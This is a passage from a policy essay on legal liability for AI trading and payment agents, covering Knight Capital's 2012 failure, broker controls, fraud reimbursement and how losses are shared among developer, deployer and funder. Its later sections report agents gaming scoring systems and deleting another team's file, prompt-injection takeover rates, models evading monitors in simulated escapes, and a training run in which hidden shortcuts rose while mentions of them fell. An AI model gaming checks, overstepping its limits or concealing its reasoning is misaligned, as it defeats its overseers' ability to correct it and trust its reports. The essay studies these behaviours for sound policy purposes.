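On 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Because the count no longer worked, the server kept sending small orders for customer orders that were already complete. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem during live trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

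In about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with a net $3.5bn of stocks it had not meant to buy and had sold a net $3.15bn of others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460m on these positions.

The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2m limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop new orders. Knight's main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits. Staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The chief executive's annual certificate was also defective, because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

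Knight agreed to pay a $12m penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The case was the SEC's first under the Market Access Rule.

### Who paid, and what the penalty added

Knight bore the $460m loss, which fell mainly on its shareholders. Its share price dropped by about three-quarters in two days, and a group of investors then rescued the company with $400m in return for securities convertible into most of its shares. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so most traders on the other side kept their gains.

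Knight's orders also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some traders got worse prices and others got better ones. The Market Access Rule does not expressly let those who lost money sue, and a civil penalty normally goes to the US Treasury. In Britain, individuals can sue a firm for losses caused by breaches of many of the financial regulator's rules, but not for breaches of the firm's general duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers.

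The $12m penalty was about 2.6% of what Knight had already lost, so it can have added very little to the firm's financial reasons for care. Knight already had a strong reason to check its code but did not notice the danger. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5m when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, and it had fixed only the particular causes of that mistake. For losses that fall on the firm itself, a rule that requires specific checks is probably more useful than a larger fine.

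Penalties matter much more when other people bear the loss. In the earlier comparison of liability rules, oversight cost a deployer $20,000 a year, while a careless deployer expected to pay only $12,000 in damages. Suppose a regulator inspects 5% of deployers each year and fines any that lack oversight. To make oversight worthwhile, the fine would have to exceed:

under negligence: ($20,000 − $12,000) ÷ 5% = $160,000
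under strict liability: ($29,000 − $12,000) ÷ 5% = $340,000

The small trading company could pay either fine from its $1.7m. Damages large enough to have the same effect might bankrupt it.

### Whether the controls prevent accidents

There is little direct evidence on whether these rules have made runaway trading less common. The Market Access Rule had been in force for just over a year when Knight failed, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. Regulators also hear much more about bad orders that get through than about those brokers block.

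A mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022 suggests which controls work. A trader meant to sell $58m of shares but created an order to sell $444bn. Citigroup's systems blocked $255bn of it and passed the other $189bn to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4bn across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6m in 2024.

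The automatic block worked better than the warnings, and cancellation limited the damage. One incident cannot show how often such controls prevent losses, but it supports putting firm limits on an AI agent instead of relying on a person to read its alerts.

### A named manager for each system

Britain also holds individual managers responsible. Under the Senior Managers regime, a financial firm assigns each important area of its business to a named person, whom the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority must approve. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban a manager who did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent it.

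The duty covers technology a firm buys from others. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to manage the system's supplier. A manager whose agent runs on an outside developer's model could face the same complaint.

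In July 2026, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) advised the FCA on how AI might change retail finance. It describes five human roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who monitors an agent acting within set limits. The Senior Managers regime works well when AI helps people make decisions. It is harder to apply when a person only approves what an agent has prepared, and harder still when the person only observes, because the senior manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

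No firm that responded to the Mills Review wanted to change the basic model of accountability, but many wanted to know what "reasonable steps" would involve. The review recommends that firms keep testing AI systems after launch, detect when the systems exceed their limits, and be able to show how their controls worked. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regime to stay unchanged, with clarification on autonomous AI.

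It makes more sense to hold senior managers responsible than a reviewer with 14 seconds per order, because managers can delay a launch or hire more staff. Mills also sees personal accountability as a check on firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of doing business. But the regime covers only firms that regulators authorise, so general-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside it. Mills reports that about 26% of British adults trust these chatbots for financial advice, and that few people realise they may have no formal route to compensation.

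### Customers who bring their own agents

American regulators have said more about agents that brokers use than about agents that customers connect to their accounts. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, first discussed the risks of AI agents in a December 2025 report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that its observations about agents create no new requirements and that FINRA's existing rules still apply.

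FINRA went further in its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026. It suggested that brokers give agents narrow access, keep detailed logs, make clear who can shut an agent down, and keep agents out of trading and payment systems (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). Keeping an agent out of trading systems makes sense if it answers a broker's emails, but a customer's trading agent could not work without access to them.

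After Robinhood launched its service, lawmakers questioned the SEC about the safety of agentic trading, as Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), written by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, lists several questions that remained unsettled in July:

- Does an agent that chooses trades for a customer give "investment advice", and if so, is the adviser its developer or the platform?
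- Does a company that connects agents to the market count as a broker?
- Who has the necessary intent if an agent places and cancels orders by its own logic?

American commodities law defines spoofing, a form of market manipulation, as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it.

The Market Access Rule applies despite these uncertainties, and it also covers customers who direct their own trading. The broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange must apply its limits first. Robinhood's terms cannot remove a broker's duties to the regulator.

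Limits on each customer do not stop many agents from making the same mistake at once. Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms that connect agents support Claude, and that at least 50,000 Robinhood customers had tried agent accounts within a month. If 50,000 agents each sold $2,000 of the same share after misreading a headline, every order could pass its broker's checks, but the sales would total $100m. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that human review is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. The Bank is considering kill switches and circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move.

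### When an agent pays a fraudster

In payments, the firm best placed to stop a loss is usually a bank. British law distinguishes between authorised and unauthorised payments. Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that a payment is authorised if the customer consented in the form agreed with the bank, typically by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint. This is true even if an AI agent chose the goods and filled in the details. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment unless it can show that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

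A customer who gives an agent a card and PIN may have authorised whatever it buys. Coyle cites decisions by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and banks, that suggest unrestricted access can have this effect. But the bank must generally refund a payment if it skipped a security check with the customer that the law required.

Britain makes an exception to the rule that customers bear the cost of payments they authorised. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most individuals whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost equally. The sending bank can deduct up to £100 and can usually refuse a customer who was grossly negligent.

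Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a builder's £6,000 invoice, but a fraudster has sent the agent a copy with a different account number. Who bears the loss could depend on how the agent made the payment:

| What happened | Authorised? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer approved the payment after seeing the false details | Yes | The two banks, apart from any deduction |
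| The agent paid under a permission given in advance | Probably | Unclear, possibly the customer |
| The fraudster stole the agent's access and made the payment | No | The customer's bank |

The second case is the gap Coyle identifies. The reimbursement scheme protects people who were deceived, but here the fraudster deceived the agent, and the customer made no decision at the time. A customer who glanced at the false invoice and pressed "approve" could get a refund, while one who had delegated the task might not.

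It would be better to treat deceiving the agent as deceiving its user. The receiving bank is best placed to notice a fraudster's account, whether a person or an agent sent the money. The bank could still refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent in setting up the agent, for example by ignoring repeated warnings and giving it unlimited access to their savings. Banks could fairly object that they would be paying for weaknesses in software they did not build. A rule letting them recover part of the cost from a careless agent provider would answer that objection.

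Mills notes that payment rules assume a human approver and that Britain has no standard way for a customer to delegate a range of financial tasks to an agent. The review proposes revocable permissions with a clear scope and limits. Mills expects banks to ask customers to confirm each step until liability is settled. Robinhood (2026) says its customers can already choose to approve every card purchase an agent makes.

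The reimbursement scheme does not cover mistakes that don't involve fraud. If an agent buys the wrong train ticket from an honest seller, the customer has to rely on the contract, consumer law or the card company's dispute process. Coyle points out that a credit card offers an advantage here, because the card company commonly suspends the charge while it investigates. With a bank transfer, the money has already left the customer's account.

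### Exchanges without a broker

On many decentralised exchanges, software on a blockchain holds pools of tokens and swaps one kind for another at a price set by a formula. Anyone with a wallet's private key, the secret code that controls it, can trade. No broker checks the order, and normally nobody can reverse the trade.

The company that provides an agent's wallet can take over part of the broker's role. Mavrou, in *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep*, describes Coinbase wallets that let developers limit how much an agent spends and how often. Such limits work best when enforced outside the agent. Mavrou reports that two agents spent 11 days asking each other for clarification and ran up more than $47,000 in fees. Rodrigo Coelho, whose company investigated the case, warned that the bug causing an agent to overspend could also break its budget counter. Knight had a similar problem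 when its router failed to track the shares it had traded.

A wallet limit that the deployer can raise is weaker than one under a broker's exclusive control. A law could require wallet companies to control the limits themselves, but a deployer could switch to free wallet software that has none. Many people reach decentralised exchanges through a website whose operator could block suspicious trades, but an agent can bypass the website and send its instructions straight to the blockchain.

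The EU's regulation on crypto-assets does not cover fully decentralised services that have no intermediary. It is also hard to find anyone else to regulate. The people who wrote an exchange's software may be unable to stop a trade, and the token holders who can vote to change the software may be numerous and anonymous, even where the law could make them personally liable.

Public blockchains keep a permanent record of every trade, which is more than many brokers' customers can see, but the record identifies only the wallet and not its owner.

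The broker model can therefore work where a company still controls an agent's access to its money, for example by holding the wallet's key or exchanging its tokens for dollars. It does not work for an agent that holds its own key and trades entirely on a blockchain. The law would have to require the deployer of such an agent to post a bond and install spending limits and a way to shut it down before releasing it.

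## Dividing a loss among developer, deployer and funder

Bonds, spending limits and shutdown mechanisms are mostly the deployer's job. But the developer trained the model, and other people may have supplied the money. When an agent causes a loss, a court or legislature has to decide how much each party should bear.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a trading agent has access to the open internet but hardly needs it. Removing that access would cost the company running the agent $5,000 a year in lost convenience. The developer could remove the same risk with extra training, at $20,000 per customer. The funder would have to pay a consultant $50,000 just to discover the problem. Holding the company liable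 gives it a reason to remove the access.

In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi asked instead who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. This test suits AI agents better because a company may control the cheapest precaution without knowing about the danger.

The principle points to a single party only when one precaution is enough. An agent is usually safest if the developer has trained it well and the deployer has restricted it, so both need a reason to be careful. A funder can rarely do either, but a large one can refuse to invest until the company buys insurance or hires a reviewer.

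The deployer also chooses the model, and public tests can now help with that choice. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Cheating included tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

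These figures do not give the chance that a trading agent will break into a supplier's computers. They are also imprecise. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is so large that a deployer that chose the worst model for unsupervised trading would now struggle to argue that it could not have known about the risk.

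A model with a low cheating rate can still be unsafe in other ways. Gray Swan also tested whether strangers could take over an agent with hidden instructions, and Google's newest models were among the best. The attacks succeeded only 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 东方财富网. A deployer whose agent reads web pages should check both the cheating rate and the takeover rate.

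Models from the same developer can cheat at very different rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### What only the developer can change

A deployer can monitor an agent by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes before acting, or by having a second AI model review them. How well this works depends partly on how the developer trained the agent's model.

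The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

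In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers (Pachocki, 2026) trace some of these changes to decisions made during development. They report that models which predict text better before any further training can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can make it better at controlling its written reasoning. These abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but a deployer controls none of their causes.

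*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

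Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that this number grew in line with the signs:

unmentioned at the start: 1,000 × 11.2% = 112
unmentioned at the end: 1,260 × 36.4% = 459

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, even though the number of hidden shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

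A deployer who bought such a model could keep complete logs and still miss a shortcut. A presumption based on missing records would not help the victim, because no records would be missing. The deployer might also have had no way to check beforehand. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist.

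*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that developers should not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to examine it. Courts could support this principle by assigning a developer a larger share of a loss when its training made the agent's behaviour harder to detect.

### Several shares, joint liability and contribution

When a court finds two parties liable for the same loss, it can divide the payment in different ways. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so if one can't pay, the victim doesn't recover that share.

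Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party. A party that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, which is called contribution. This moves the risk that one defendant is insolvent from the victim to the other defendants.

English law generally makes parties who are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. Under a 1978 Act, the court then sets each party's contribution at what is "just and equitable" given its responsibility. The new EU product liability directive also imposes joint and several liability. The rule varies among American states. Texas normally applies joint and several liability only to a defendant that bears more than 50% of the responsibility, while California abolished it for pain and suffering in 1986 but kept it for economic losses.

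A court may give a developer different shares of different losses. In the trading example, the company could have capped and monitored its agent's orders, so a court might put only 20% of the $3m loss from false orders on the developer. The developer could have done more about a model that hacks its way round obstacles, so its share of the $1m break-in might be 60%:

developer's share = 20% × $3m + 60% × $1m = $1.2m

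That is 30% of the $4m total. The company's share is the other $2.8m.

### Making one party pay first

Victims may find it hard to work out who was responsible for what. The law can spare them this by channelling liability, which means directing every claim to one party.

The oldest large example is nuclear power, where international conventions from the 1960s make only the operator of a plant liable to the victims of an accident. The operator is strictly liable and must have insurance or other financial security, usually up to a fixed limit. A company that supplied a defective reactor owes the victims nothing, and the operator can recover from it only if their contract allows this or the supplier intended the harm. Insurers can then concentrate their money on one policy instead of covering the same accident separately for every supplier.

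The arrangement also encourages suppliers to build reactors. In 2010 India gave operators a wider right to recover from suppliers of defective equipment, and Western reactor builders, worried about that risk, started no plants there over the next decade. But protecting suppliers from liability gives them less financial reason to find design faults. Safety regulators partly make up for this in the nuclear industry, but AI developers face much less supervision.

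Under a 2018 British Act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable, which may include the manufacturer. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper from a European think tank, proposes a similar system for AI agents. Insurers would compensate victims promptly and then seek the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm.

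This would be especially useful after a market accident. A trader who bought 1,000 shares at the distorted price lost $300, too little to justify investigating how a developer trained its model, but an insurer that had paid $4m could afford to investigate. A legislature could not copy the 2018 Act unchanged, though, because it covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss.

Two European proposals would also give victims a defendant who is easier to sue. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. It distinguished a "frontend" operator, who runs and benefits from a system, from a "backend" operator, who continuously supplies essential technology or data. Both could be jointly and severally liable. In a 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, law professor Andrea Bertolini recommended a simpler version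 that would hold a single responsible operator strictly liable.

A single operator is easier to sue than a chain of companies, but nuclear plants usually belong to large utilities or the state, not to companies as small as these trading companies. Channelling every claim to an uninsured company with $1.7m would leave victims worse off than letting them sue the developer as well. Both proposals would also exclude most trading agents if the EU kept the AI Act's current list of high-risk systems.

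### Who pays in the trading example

Assume that the law lets the victims recover all $4m, including the $3m that it would normally exclude as pure economic loss. The company has $1.7m left, and the developer is solvent and its share of the loss is 30%. The last row of the table applies proportionate shareholder liability, so the funder, with its 40% stake, pays 40% of whatever the company cannot pay.

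| Rule | Company pays | Developer pays | Funder pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone | $1.7m | $0 | $0 | $1.7m |
| Several shares | $1.7m | $1.2m | $0 | $2.9m |
| Joint and several | $1.7m | $2.3m | $0 | $4m |
| Deployer plus funder | $1.7m | $0 | $0.92m | $2.62m |

Under several liability, the company owes $2.8m but can pay only $1.7m, so the victims lose the other $1.1m. The data supplier recovers about 84% of its loss and the traders about 69% of theirs, because the supplier can collect a larger part of its claim from the solvent developer.

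Under joint and several liability, the developer pays $2.3m, although its share is $1.2m. It can claim the extra $1.1m from the company, but the company has nothing left. The developer still ends up paying $2.3m if the victims collect the full $4m from it first, because it can then recover only $1.7m.

Developers can fairly object that they would be covering what a customer can't pay as well as paying for their own mistakes. But someone has to bear the $1.1m, and the developer, unlike the traders and the data supplier, had a chance to check whether the company was insured before licensing the model.

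The rules also differ in how much care they encourage. In the earlier example of a company without enough money, there was a 5% chance each year of the $4m loss, and $60,000 of testing and monitoring would reduce it to 2%. Suppose the developer could instead reduce the chance from 5% to 4% with $20,000 of extra training for this customer. If both are strictly liable, each precaution would save the parties the following amounts a year:

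| Rule | Company's $60,000 precautions | Developer's $20,000 training |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone | $51,000 for the company | $0 |
| Several shares | $51,000 for the company | $12,000 |
| Joint and several | $51,000 for the company | $23,000 |
| Deployer plus funder | $51,000 for the company, $27,600 for the funder | $0 |
| Saving to society | $120,000 | $40,000 |

Both precautions are worth their cost to society, but none of the four rules makes both worthwhile for those who would pay for them. Only joint and several liability gives the developer enough reason to improve its training. The company's precautions are worthwhile only under the funder's liability, because the company and funder together save $78,600. The funder would have to use its influence or contribute some of the money to get the company to take them.

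Sharing the loss with the developer does not make this company less careful, since it loses its last $1.7m either way, but it could make a richer deployer less careful. A bank that had to pay the full $4m would save $120,000 a year by taking the same precautions. With a 70% share it would save only $84,000, so it would no longer pay for precautions that cost $100,000.

Combining joint liability with the funder's liability does not quite solve the problem. If the funder covered 40% of the company's unpaid $1.1m, it would pay $440,000 and the developer would pay $1.86m. The company and funder would together save $64,200 by taking precautions, which is enough to justify their cost. But the developer's saving from better training would fall to $18,600, just below the cost of that training. Any amount one party pays reduces what another owes, so dividing strict liability into shares tends to leave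 each party paying less than the full cost of the harm.

The law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz showed in 1989 that negligence avoids this difficulty if the parties can pay and courts set the standard of care correctly. Each party can then avoid its whole liability by being careful, so the developer has good reason to spend the $20,000. A legislature could add manufacturer residual liability to cover accidents that happen despite everyone's care. It would still need to require insurance for cases where only the company was careless, because victims could otherwise collect only $1.7m.

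### How an indemnity can undo the division

A contract can change who bears a loss after a court has divided it. A developer's licence may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's liability. The deployer then has to repay the developer for any damages the developer owes to outsiders.

If the deployer is a bank, it reimburses the developer for the $1.2m the court orders the developer to pay. The developer then has no more reason to improve its model than if the bank had been solely liable.

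If the deployer is the small trading company, an indemnity can hurt the victims too. Take several shares again, and suppose the company goes bankrupt. The victims claim $2.8m from it, and the developer claims back its $1.2m under the indemnity. The $1.7m now has to cover $4m of claims, so each creditor receives 42.5 cents per dollar:

victims: $1.2m from the developer + 42.5% × $2.8m = $2.39m
developer's final cost: $1.2m − 42.5% × $1.2m = $0.69m

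The victims lose $510,000 because of a contract they never saw. Under joint and several liability they would receive the full $4m, because the developer would have to make up whatever the company can't pay. The indemnity would then be almost worthless to the developer, which is another advantage of that rule when deployers are small.

Developers can also indemnify their customers. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to cover many business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. A developer that trusted its safety training could make a similar promise about break-ins. It might also know better than a judge which party can prevent a particular kind of harm at the lowest cost.

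There is good reason to allow indemnities between companies that can negotiate, but many deployers have to accept the developer's standard terms. Interface notes that deployers often bear an unjust share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power. Construction law offers a possible solution. Most American states restrict clauses that make a subcontractor pay for the main contractor's own negligence. A similar rule for AI would let a deployer agree to cover losses from its own settings and instructions, but would stop a developer from passing on the cost of its careless training. The rule would also have to cover clauses that limit contribution, since preventing the deployer from claiming money back from the developer can have the same effect.

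### Careless deployers or uncorrected models

Opponents of developer liability argue that it makes deployers careless. A deployer that knows someone else will pay has less reason to cap the agent's orders or remove its internet access, and may choose a cheap model that cheats often. This danger would be greatest if the developer had to pay for everything, because the deployer's precautions would then save it nothing in damages.

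American hospitals provide some evidence for this concern. The economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied births between 1989 and 2001, as states changed their liability laws. Complications during labour became less common where states limited joint and several liability. Currie and MacLeod attribute this to doctors having to bear more of the cost of their own mistakes once patients could collect less from a hospital. The result applies better to a bank than to the trading company, which would lose all its money under either rule.

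A developer can also respond to liability by controlling its customers more closely. It could require approval before a new customer's agent trades, or charge more for access to the open internet. Under joint and several liability, the expected cost of licensing its model to the trading company is 5% × $2.3m = $115,000 a year. If the company had enough insurance to pay its own share, the cost would fall to $60,000. The developer could therefore offer insured customers a discount of up to $55,000, which would give them a reason to buy insurance.

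Opponents of leaving liability with the deployer worry that nobody will correct faults in the model. Each deployer sees only a few of its agent's mistakes and cannot retrain the model. The developer can compare incidents across thousands of customers, and one improvement in training may protect all of them. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. A deployer's order limits can reduce the damage from such a model but can't remove what it has learned.

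Making deployers pay for accidents could plausibly push developers to compete on safety when public tests reveal a model's faults. Deployers should then prefer a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs to one that cheats in 62.8%. This is much less likely to work for hidden faults, such as a model taking shortcuts without mentioning them, because customers can't reward a developer for avoiding a problem they can't see. Small deployers may also care more about price than safety, because they would never pay for most of the harm.

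Interface would divide responsibility according to an agent's autonomy, which it ranks in five levels. At the lowest two, the agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision and the user remains largely liable. Responsibility begins to shift to the developer at the third and fourth levels, and the developer bears most of it at the fifth, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement. The reasoning comes from self-driving cars, whose passengers can do little to prevent a crash.

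But a deployer often chooses how much autonomy an agent has, as Robinhood's customers do, while a passenger in a self-driving car does not choose how much of the driving the software can do. Shifting liability to the developer whenever the deployer stopped checking would again reward deployers for giving up control. A better version would shift liability only for autonomy that the deployer could not reasonably have limited.

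Both concerns are justified, but they apply to different precautions. Deployers should bear most of a loss caused by excessive access, missing order limits or a model with well-known faults. Developers should bear most of it when customers could not have discovered the fault that caused it, especially if the developer's training of the model had concealed that fault. A third party who loses money should be able to collect from either, leaving the two to settle the shares between themselves.

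The developer's share should usually be smaller when a deployer downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. The developer can't see how the deployer uses the model, add limits later or cut off access after an accident. If the model was free, the developer also earned no fee that could cover the risk. The four downloadable models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, so a company that lets one of them trade without supervision takes a risk it can look up in advance.
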